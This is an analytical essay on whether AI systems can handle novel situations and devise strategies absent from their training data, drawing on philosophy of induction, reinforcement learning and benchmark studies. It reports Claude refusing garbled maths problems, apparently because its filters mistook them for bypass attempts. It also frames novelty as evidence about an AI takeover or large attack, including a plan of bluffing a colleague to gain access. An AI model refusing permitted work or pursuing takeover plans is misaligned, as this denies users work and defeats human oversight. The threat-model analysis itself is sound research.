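Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" means blue if observed before t and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date. Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates with a longer record of use in successful predictions. Many philosophers object that this makes the choice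 depend too much on historical accident.

Another reply is that the emeralds in our sample are grue only because we looked at them before t. If nobody had looked, they would still have been green, but they would not have been grue, so our sample is a poor guide to whether other emeralds are grue. Critics object that a speaker of the grue language could make the same argument against "green". *Counterfactuals and Grue* (Warren, 2021) distinguishes two forms of this objection and argues that both fail, for different reasons. If Warren is right, some descriptions are better than others because of how the world works, and not just because we are used to them.

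*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as two cases of one kind of relativity and proves a general theorem that covers both. W. V. Quine's solution in "Natural Kinds" was that science gradually replaces our intuitive sense of similarity with a better one, in which things are similar to the extent that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine" (passage reproduced in the blog post *Quine on evolving similarity*). For a particular task, we can ask only that two situations be interchangeable for the purpose of choosing what to do.

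### The reference class problem

Statisticians meet the same difficulty when they estimate the chance of a single event. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons is to reach 80. The records give different rates for 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. The class of people who match this customer in every respect contains only the customer, whose age at death nobody knows yet. Deciding which class to use is called the reference class problem, and it also involves choosing a level of description.

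The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This often helps, but sometimes more than one class qualifies. There may be good figures for 50-year-old smokers and for 50-year-old runners but none for people who are both, and neither of the first two classes is narrower than the other. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that do not define it by frequencies.

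Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the reference class problem when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for one individual taken alone. A company that uses a language model to answer a million complaints can therefore find out which differences between complaints matter, whereas someone asking about the first takeover has only a single case and cannot use the tools this way.

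*Second-Order Induction* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) models people who predict from similar past cases and also use those cases to learn how much weight each attribute deserves. The data single out one best way to measure similarity when there are many observations and few relevant variables. When there are few observations and many variables, several ways usually fit equally well, and finding even one is computationally hard. History contains few coups and conquests, and they differ from each other in many respects, so people who know the same history can disagree about what it is a precedent for without either side being mistaken.

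A single case can also change which earlier cases are relevant. In a country that has only ever elected men as president, voters might think those elections are little evidence of a woman's chances. When a woman wins, the record of women's victories grows by only one, but voters also learn that sex matters less than they had thought, so all the earlier elections become relevant. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Learning What is Similar*, use this kind of learning to explain why one precedent can shift beliefs by more than its effect on the frequencies would justify.

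### Descriptions that determine what to do

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, had to answer this question in practice. Their systems face too many situations to learn about each one separately, so the researchers group situations and have the system learn one response per group. They call this state abstraction. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the existing methods into one framework. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of such a task. It specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the chance that an action leads from one situation to another.

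The strictest grouping in this framework puts two situations together only if each action brings the same reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. The loosest requires only that the same action be best in both. Under all of them, a description can leave out any detail that makes no difference to the task.

We can call a description action-sufficient if nearly the same action is right in every situation that fits it. In the rowing club example, "time the vote so that opponents miss it" is not quite sufficient, because the trick fails if absent members can vote by post. Adding "and absent members cannot vote" fixes this, and the longer description surely has precedents too.

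Action-sufficiency carries over from coarser descriptions to finer ones, the opposite direction from precedent, because an action that suits everybody in a group also suits everybody in any smaller part of it. As we drop detail, a situation goes from new to precedented, and its description goes from sufficient to insufficient. If some level of description is both precedented and sufficient, the training data contain an example whose action would also work here. If no way of dropping detail leads to such a level, the training data contain no suitable example to copy.

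A precedent helps a model only if the model represents the description under which the new situation matches the precedent. The premise that learned habits work only near precedent can therefore be stated more clearly. A habit can be expected to work when some description of the situation has a precedent, contains enough information to determine the right action, and is represented in the model.

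Requiring exactly the same best action would often be too strict. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that exact grouping achieves nothing in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. They allow groups whose members are only similar, and prove limits on the cost. Suppose that, for every action, the long-run value of taking it differs by at most ε between members of a group. Planning with the groups then loses at most

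2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible behaviour. Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. With γ = 0.9, which roughly means looking ten steps ahead, the limit is 200ε. With γ = 0.99, or about a hundred steps, it is 20,000ε. These are worst cases, but they show why a description that is good enough for a short task may be too coarse for a long plan.

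The best level also depends on how much experience is available. A finer description can keep important differences that a coarser one would blur, but it leaves fewer examples in each group. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh) proposes a statistical test for choosing between levels when data are limited. A system can also carry the grouping itself from one task to another. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) measures the benefit by comparing how long a system takes to find the best behaviour in a new task with and without information from an earlier one.

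A description can be detailed enough for copying an expert but too coarse for learning by trial and reward. Suppose a driver can turn left and reach junction A, or turn right, collect a reward of 1 on the way, and reach junction B. At both junctions the best action is to go straight on, which earns 10 at A and nothing at B. A learner who copies a good driver can safely treat the junctions as the same place. But a learner who relies on rewards and cannot tell the junctions apart will give both the same value, say 5. Turning right then seems to be worth 6 and turning left 5, although the true values are 1 and 10. Li and colleagues found that the loosest grouping, which combines situations that share a best action, can mislead a learner in this way. Language models learn both by imitating text and by trial and reward, so they may need a different description for each.

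### An example from chess

In the chess ending of king and pawn against king, White tries to get the pawn to the far side of the board, where it can become a queen, and Black tries to stop it. There are at most 64 × 64 × 48 × 2 = 393,216 ways to place the three pieces and choose whose turn it is. A computer can list them all, so it is easy to check what each description leaves out.

A pawn ending with White to move has many precedents, but that description doesn't determine which move wins. If White's king is on d3, the pawn is on e3 and Black's king is on e6, White wins by moving the king to e4. Pushing the pawn to e4 instead lets Black's king come to e5 and hold a draw. But if White's king is on e4 and the pawn is on e2, with Black's king still on e6, pushing the pawn one square wins because it leaves Black to move.

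A better description includes the opposition. Two kings are in opposition when they face each other with one square between them. Neither may step next to the other, so the player who has to move must give way. Leaving out the files at the edge of the board, there are 24 positions in which White's king is directly in front of its pawn and in opposition to Black's king on the same file, because the pawn can be on any of six files and any rank from the second to the fifth. White wins all 24 if it is Black's turn, but only the six with the pawn on the fifth rank if it is White's turn. The other 18 are then draws.

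White's king can step into each of these 24 positions from four neighbouring squares, which gives 96 positions where White wins by moving the king to take the opposition in front of the pawn. A player who has understood the idea from ten of them can play the other 86 correctly without having seen them. Those 86 are new if described by their exact squares, but not if described by the opposition.

The condition about the edge matters because the same step only draws if the pawn is on the a-file or the h-file. Black's king can settle in the corner in front of the pawn, and White cannot drive it out. A learner whose examples all had pawns in the middle of the board would have no evidence that the file matters. The shorter description would fit its training data perfectly but fail for pawns on the edge. We can look for precedents in the training data, but we need to know how the game works to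 judge whether a description is sufficient.

To test whether a model represents the opposition, we could give it unseen positions from the 96, along with near copies that require a different move. A model that follows the general look of the board would treat the two kinds alike. The next section covers experiments that use the same approach to study rule learning in language models.

### New combinations of known parts

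Many plans are new only in how they combine familiar steps. Suppose an actor knows 20 techniques and makes a 10-step plan that can use any of them at each step. There are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible plans, so a training set with a billion different ones would cover about one in 10,000. Even if no technique can appear twice, there are about 670 billion plans. Almost any plan of this kind is therefore new as a sequence, but that alone is weak evidence about whether it would work.

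The answer depends on how the steps affect one another. We can count the separate values a model would need in order to learn how well each choice works.

| What the result depends on | Values to learn |
|---|---|
| Each step on its own | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| Each pair of neighbouring steps | 9 × 400 = 3,600 |
| Every pair of steps | 45 × 400 = 18,000 |
| The whole sequence at once | 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³ |

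Training data could easily cover the first three rows, and a model that had learned those values could judge plans it had never seen. A new sequence leaves the model with no basis for judging a plan only in the last row.

Parts combine safely when, after each step, the situation can be described in a way that has precedent and is enough to choose the next action, whatever steps came before. Well-designed software works this way. A sorting routine needs a list and does not depend on how another program produced it, so a programmer can connect the two for the first time and expect the result to work.

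In other cases the interaction is new. Two medicines may each be safe alone and dangerous together, and a doctor who has only seen patients take one at a time has no precedent for the pair. This is especially common in plans that involve other people. A bluff in the third step can make a colleague suspicious, so a request in the seventh step that would normally have succeeded fails. The description "ask a colleague for access" is enough when the colleague is trusting, but after the bluff it also has to include what the colleague suspects.

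Long plans can also fail because the chance of an error grows with each step. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds only about 60% of the time, even if every step and every interaction is familiar. A model's failure on a long new sequence therefore does not by itself show that the model could not handle the new combination. To show that, one would have to compare its performance with its performance on a familiar sequence of the same length.

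### Three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, and her terms are useful for naming these cases. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when someone compares an atom to a solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules or a style. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. One of Boden's examples of this third kind is Arnold Schoenberg's decision to compose without a home key.

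Most of the 10¹³ plans are combinational, and habits can be enough for them if the interactions are familiar. Playing one of the 86 unseen chess positions correctly is modestly exploratory, since the position is new but the idea that determines the move is not. A transformational plan would reach its goal in a way that no example in the training data illustrates, so no precedented description would be sufficient. This is the clearest case of a new strategy, where strategy means the overall way a plan's steps are meant to bring about its goal. A combinational plan can come close if it depends on an interaction that nobody has recorded.

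Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The argument from lack of precedent concerns the first kind, with the model in place of the person. For example, a method that a government used once and kept secret has a historical precedent, but it is new to the model because it is not in the training data.

The line between exploring and transforming also depends on the level of description. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins showed in 2006 that one can treat transformational creativity as exploration of a larger space, whose points are the possible sets of rules. Composing without a home key breaks the rules of tonal harmony, but artists had often dropped rules that everyone else followed. Anyone who calls a plan transformational therefore has to say which rules it changes, and whether knowing that people have changed rules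 before would help someone find it.

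## How do language models cope when the surface or the underlying structure is new?

Current language models can usually still solve a problem when its names, numbers or wording change but its structure stays the same. New structure is harder, at least for small models, which often fail when they have to combine skills they learned separately or give up a familiar method. The strongest models have improved very quickly on games designed to be unlike anything they had seen, but that type of game may no longer have been new to them by the time they improved.

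### Novelty in GPT-2's text

In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 the openings of 1,000 web texts and had it continue them. They searched its 7.7 billion words of training data for pieces of these continuations, then did the same for the original human-written continuations. A piece counted as new if it appeared neither in the training data nor earlier in the same text.

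| Piece of text | New in human text | New in GPT-2's text |
|---|---|---|
| Two words and the grammatical link between them | 5% | 3% |
| The structure of a whole sentence, without its words | 65% | 67% |

GPT-2's word pairings were less novel than people's, but its sentence structures were slightly more novel. The word-pair measure keeps the words and ignores most of the sentence, while the structure measure covers the whole sentence and ignores the words. A whole sentence can have so many structures that most are new even in human writing, so the 67% figure is good evidence that GPT-2 was not just copying, but weak evidence of originality.

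The result also depended on how GPT-2 sampled its words. In the table, it sampled each word from the 40 most likely candidates. When it sampled from its whole vocabulary, even its short word sequences were new more often than those in human text, but the writing got worse. GPT-2 used 94% of the words it coined grammatically, but what it wrote did not always make sense. For example, it described a "no-knockout" version of something in which "you can actually be knocked out". It also sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

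### The same problem with a new surface

To test whether a model relies on surface details, researchers keep the calculation in a problem and change everything else. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) gives an example with two problems. In the first, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each, so it earns (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485 dollars. Both problems fit the formula (a − b − c)d. For a model that has learned from the first, the second has a precedent in its formula, which is enough to choose the calculation.

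Many of these tests start from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems. One test, GSM-Plus, changes the numbers, rewords the question or adds useless information. *Adaptive Multi-Expert Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Routing and Uncertainty-Guided Aggregation* (2026) lists early results in which GPT-4 fell from 93% on GSM8K to 86% on GSM-Plus, GPT-3.5 from 74% to 61%, and the open model LLaMA-2-70B from 57% to 40%. Extra training on maths did not prevent a fall for MetaMath-7B, which went from 67% to 44%.

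To build another test, GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. They reported lower scores on the new versions across 25 models and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning. But the scores could also have fallen because the models had seen the original problems in training and remembered some answers, which would have made their original scores too high.

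Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. The 50 versions of a problem share its difficulty, so 5,000 answers carry much less information than answers to 5,000 unrelated problems would. Their statistical model allows for this and for the size of the numbers:

log-odds of a correct answer = uᵢ + αV + βγ.

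Here uᵢ depends on how hard source problem i is, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. The term γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, about 2.6 for Janet's eggs and 7.4 for the laboratory. If α is reliably below zero, models do worse on new versions even after we allow for the larger numbers.

Without the γ term, only 8 of the 20 models did reliably worse on the new versions. Adding it removed the effect in 4 of them, because the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

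The other 12 models may have lost a point or two, because a fall that small is hard to tell from chance with 100 source problems. The reanalysis covers only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Newer models do better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. When distracting material was added, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed. New formatting and paraphrases had little effect on the stronger models.

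Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, went much further with problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They garbled the text in 13 ways, for example by reversing every word, mixing in a second problem word by word, or writing the question in a zigzag. The prompt explained how to undo the garbling where this was necessary. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but the open models Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B lost 47% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the garbled text as an attempt to bypass them.

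The open models' losses may reflect trouble reading the text more than trouble reasoning about it. Garbling can break the usual tokens into unfamiliar fragments. The open models coped fairly well when the changes left words intact, but some scored zero when the changes split words into separate letters.

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, tried to make small models less sensitive to surface changes by training them to work with formulas. Their method has four steps:

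1. A larger model finds the numbers that matter and replaces them with symbols such as in0 and in1.
2. The small model solves the problem in symbols.
3. A script extracts the formulas from its solution.
4. An equation solver puts the numbers back in and calculates the answer.

Copying worked examples was not enough, because the small models also learned the incidental details of each example. Gao and colleagues therefore added training by trial and reward. A model earned one reward if its formula gave the right answer and another for being close to the correct formula:

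r = r_max × (1 − edits / length).

"Edits" is the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace, and "length" is the number of symbols in the longer formula. If the correct formula is "in0 + in1 = out0" and the model writes a minus sign instead of the plus, one symbol in five is wrong and the reward is 0.8 × r_max.

In models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this removed almost all of the loss from changed numbers and much of the loss from distracting information. But part of the gain comes from the set-up. The first step hides the numbers, so problems that differ only in their numbers look identical to the small model. A larger model selects the relevant numbers, and the solver does the arithmetic. The small models also improved on other tests of mathematics and reasoning, which is better evidence that they learned something general.

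### New combinations and new methods

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics test based on Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity. The researchers generate its problems from 40 templates, so they can control what a model is trained on and what it is then tested on.

| Kind of generalization | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
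| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words one can make from a given stock of letters, case by case | Count the words of length n, for any n, when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters |

Working case by case becomes impractical in the last test, but there is a short solution. With an unlimited stock of letters, there would be 3ⁿ words of length n. The limited stock rules out only the three words that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, which is 240 for n = 5.

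Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. Exploratory generalization improved unevenly. On logic puzzles, the model started at 30% and gained 61 points at the difficulty it had practised and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the practised difficulty and 8 points on harder problems.

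The model also got much better at the separate skills in the compositional tests, but this rarely helped it combine them. Its score on transformative problems stayed near zero in most cases. In one family of problems, about the rank of a matrix, the untrained model had been unusually good at those that needed a new method, but training on the familiar method removed this advantage.

A model with 7 billion parameters may fail at a combined problem because the problem is too hard for it, whether or not the combination is new. Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All four were nearly perfect on the easiest problems and fell to about zero on the hardest. But harder problems need more steps, so we can't tell how much novelty contributed to the fall. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests other causes. In about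 38% of its wrong answers at the easiest level, it had found the right answer and then changed it. As the matrix problems got harder, it spent less of its reasoning on calculation and more on guesses, although its calculations became more accurate.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so that they would know all the training data. The models solved puzzles with strings of letters, using two main operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle required two operations in a row, and the model had to write out its steps before the answer.

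On pairs of operations it had practised, a model got everything right. On new pairs it failed in revealing ways:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift only | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

An example explains the odd result in the second row. Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and shifting that gives CCYRN. Shifting APPLE first gives PPLEA, and rotating that also gives CCYRN. A model that keeps to the order it practised therefore reaches the correct answer even though its intermediate step is wrong.

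Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also report that models scored 0% on operations missing from the training data, but this is weak evidence, since the models were given no information about what a new operation does. The failure on shift–shift is stronger evidence, because training had included shifting both as a first step and as a second.

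Even so, this model had seen only three pairs, which gave it little evidence that any operation can follow any other, whereas a general language model has been trained on a vast number of procedures in different orders. The model also learned the missing pair quickly once it appeared in about 1.5 of every 10,000 training examples. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that they trained further on the puzzles.

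They support their conclusion with a theorem. With high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. When the two distributions do not overlap, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is more than B, so the theorem is consistent with any error from 0 to B. It guarantees that a model which did well in training will do well on similar problems, but it does not imply that the model will fail on different ones.

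### Rules given in words

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues gave models written descriptions of invented languages, with no examples, and asked them to write in those languages. The rules went against habits that a model would pick up from ordinary text. Five set-ups attempted each rule 50 times: GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning, OLMo-2, and a Llama-3 model not trained to follow instructions.

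One experiment tested whether models merely repeat odd material from the prompt. Two prompts listed the same rare pairs of letters. One asked for a story in ordinary English, and the other said the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's typical story, rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs with the English prompt and 57% with the new-language prompt. Three of the other set-ups also showed a clear difference. For Llama, the difference was too small to be reliable.

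The hardest task was a translation with about 17 rules for words, tenses, word order and punctuation. The correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues scored each attempt by its similarity to the correct answer, with 1 the highest score. Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning had a median of 0.65 and sometimes got the translation exactly right. GPT-4o had a median of 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 had 0. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 did far worse, even though it had handled an easier translation well. The extra steps seem to have helped a great deal when the form of the answer was unfamiliar.

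These results refute only an extreme view, that language models do nothing more than reproduce superficial patterns. The languages were also only partly new. Their descriptions used familiar ideas such as tense and kinship, and applying a list of instructions in order has many precedents. To check that the tasks were new, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers and found no relevant match. This check is less conclusive for GPT-4o and Qwen3, the models that did best, because their training data are not public.

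In their October study, which includes the example of Janet's eggs, Barman and colleagues examine whether models can find a rule and keep applying it as numbers grow. They start from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 could have been using "quus", which matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 for all others. As with Goodman's "grue", past examples cannot rule out "quus".

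Barman and colleagues tested ten open models on 214 pairs of problems. Each model had to write a formula for one problem in a pair and then use that formula to solve the other.

| Model | Solves the second problem directly | Solves it with its own formula | With its own formula and much larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models are almost equally accurate when they solve the problems directly, but the smaller one is much worse at using its own formula. Most of the additional errors with larger numbers occur after the model has found the rule. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the problems. It solved 181 of these with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the largest numbers.

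In another test, the prompt gave a procedure for adding two numbers one digit at a time. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B fell from 90% correct to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B from 82% to 0%. A 35-digit sum is seven times as long as a 5-digit one, so if the risk of error per digit stayed constant, accuracy would fall to 0.9⁷, or 48%, for Qwen and 0.82⁷, or 25%, for Llama. A constant error rate would therefore explain most of Qwen's decline, but Llama broke down on the longer sums.

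But a correct sum did not mean the model had followed the procedure. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums with 5 digits, only 24 came with the correct sequence of steps. The test also measures only how reliably the models execute a rule without a calculator or the ability to run code. Either would make long sums easy, so the test is a poor guide to what an AI system with tools can do.

### Games built to be unfamiliar

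The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to measure how well a system learns something new. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how each new version was designed in response to progress on the previous one. AI systems scored below 20% on the first version for about five years, until 2024. The second version required solvers to combine several rules. In trials with more than 400 people, the average person solved 60% of its tasks, and panels of experts solved all of them. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025).

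In March, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version of the benchmark, a set of interactive games. The player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to win. People could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It also scored 95.8% on the second version. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, verified the 100% score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up of the third version, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

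These scores could mean that the models have become good at coping with novelty, or that this type of game has become familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect the latter, warning that even carefully built puzzle collections lose their value as developers create training data aimed at them. Developers had eight months after the new games' release to prepare models for them. The same model scored both 70.3% and 100%, so the score also depends on more than the model's ability to learn a game.

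Success would still be an achievement for a model familiar with this type of game, because it can't win by repeating moves from another game and has to discover the new rules. Training can give it a general method: try each control, watch what changes, guess the goal and test the guess. The games now have precedents for this method, which is enough to get started in each of them. Both explanations can therefore be true, since the rules of each game may be new to the model while the way to approach it is familiar. The scores don't measure how a model would do where this method fails, for example in a game where a single wrong move ends play.

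Models are changing so quickly that a kind of task can be new to every leading model in March and routine by November. An argument that relies on something being unprecedented for AI therefore needs to include the date when that was true.

### Which changes still hurt current models

Few of these studies include the strongest models of 2026, and the clearest failures come from much weaker ones.

| What is new | Small or older models | Frontier models of 2026 |
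|---|---|---|
| Garbled text (Golikov and colleagues) | lose about half their accuracy | GPT-5.4 loses 3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% |
| Combination of known skills (Sun and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues) | usually fail | not tested |
| Need to abandon a familiar method (Sun and colleagues) | near zero in most cases | not tested |
| Much longer or larger version of a known task (Barman and colleagues) | sharp decline without tools | not tested |
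| Rules and goal of an interactive game | no results | 70% to 79% on the standard set-up |

Unusual text layouts still cause some trouble for frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one set of AIME problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. A person could decode either version with a pencil. Refusals can matter more than mistakes, as Claude's result shows, and they would limit what a model does in practice even if it could solve the problems.

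Long contexts are a further weakness, mostly of open models. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one go and scored only the last. All the open models they tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone, although its wording was the same. The leading commercial models were less affected. A long plan could fail for the same reason even if every step in it were familiar.

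The untested cells matter most for a takeover or a large attack, which would probably require a system to combine many skills and to change its approach when people respond. A 7-billion-parameter model's failure to combine two mathematical skills after 1,000 practice problems is weak evidence about systems that have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

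## Can a learned model produce a strategy that its training data lack?

Learned models have found chess plans that surprised grandmasters and mathematical constructions that experts had missed for decades. Most of the novelty seems to come from combining known ideas in unusual ways, although at least one mathematician who studied the best-documented result also credits the model with original ideas. In both fields a model can easily test its ideas, by playing out games or checking the steps of a proof, but such testing is much harder in politics or war.

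### Chess by habit alone

Most strong chess programs combine a neural network with search. The network evaluates a position immediately, using weights (numbers fixed by training). Search then plays out possible moves and replies before the program chooses a move. When a network plays without search, its moves depend almost entirely on what it learned in training.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess without searching ahead. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the transformer rates every legal move and makes the one with the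 highest rating, without working out the opponent's replies.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it was rated only 2299, perhaps because they exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more than people do. It also solved 95% of a set of puzzles, although only 1.3% of their starting positions were in its training data, so it was not just remembering positions. But it learned its strategy from Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues think that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the program it learned from.

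They also ran a tournament that included two other programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without search:

| Program | Network picks a move | Network rates the result of each move | Same network with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds at least 440 points in both cases. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 440-point lead scores about 93%. But better weights can make up for a lack of search, since Leela without search comes close to AlphaZero with search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search.

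The transformer sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so a win in three moves scored the same as a win in five. Because the model had no record of its plan, it could switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions.

### Unfamiliar positions and a new goal

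Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best move. They removed every training position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, without restricting it to legal moves.

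| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the excluded sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The low score on shuffled starting positions is partly misleading, because many opening moves are about equally good. On the boards full of knights, however, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 14% of the time. It had learned the rules well enough to apply them almost anywhere, but its ability to choose good moves did not generalize as far.

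Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything White has.

In Horde, the network won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White against versions of an engine that knows the variant's rules and searches ahead to work out the consequences of each move. Black's goal of capturing all of White's pieces is new, but winning material is also a good habit in ordinary chess, so the network had a precedent that was partly sufficient. White still has to checkmate the king, but with an army unlike any in the training data, and the network had no equally useful precedent for playing that side.

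The network was about as strong in Chess960 (rated 1571) as in ordinary chess (1550) when it played on Lichess, where most players do not specialise in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffled start hurts both sides. How much novelty lowers a player's results therefore depends on how well the opponent copes with it.

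### What AlphaZero found by playing itself

AlphaZero learned chess without human games. It played against itself, used search to choose its moves, and trained its network on the results. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network, so self-play led it to ideas that people had found independently.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the method in detail:

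1. Find positions where two late versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves. These positions probably involve something it learned late in training.
2. Compare the network's internal activity along the line of play AlphaZero prefers with its activity along worse lines. Find a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. Here z⁺ is the activity on the preferred line and z⁻ the activity on a worse one. The vector represents a possible concept.
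3. Train an earlier version of the network, which rarely finds AlphaZero's move in such positions, on examples of the concept. Keep the concept if this version improves on other examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Keep only the concepts that pass a test of novelty. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

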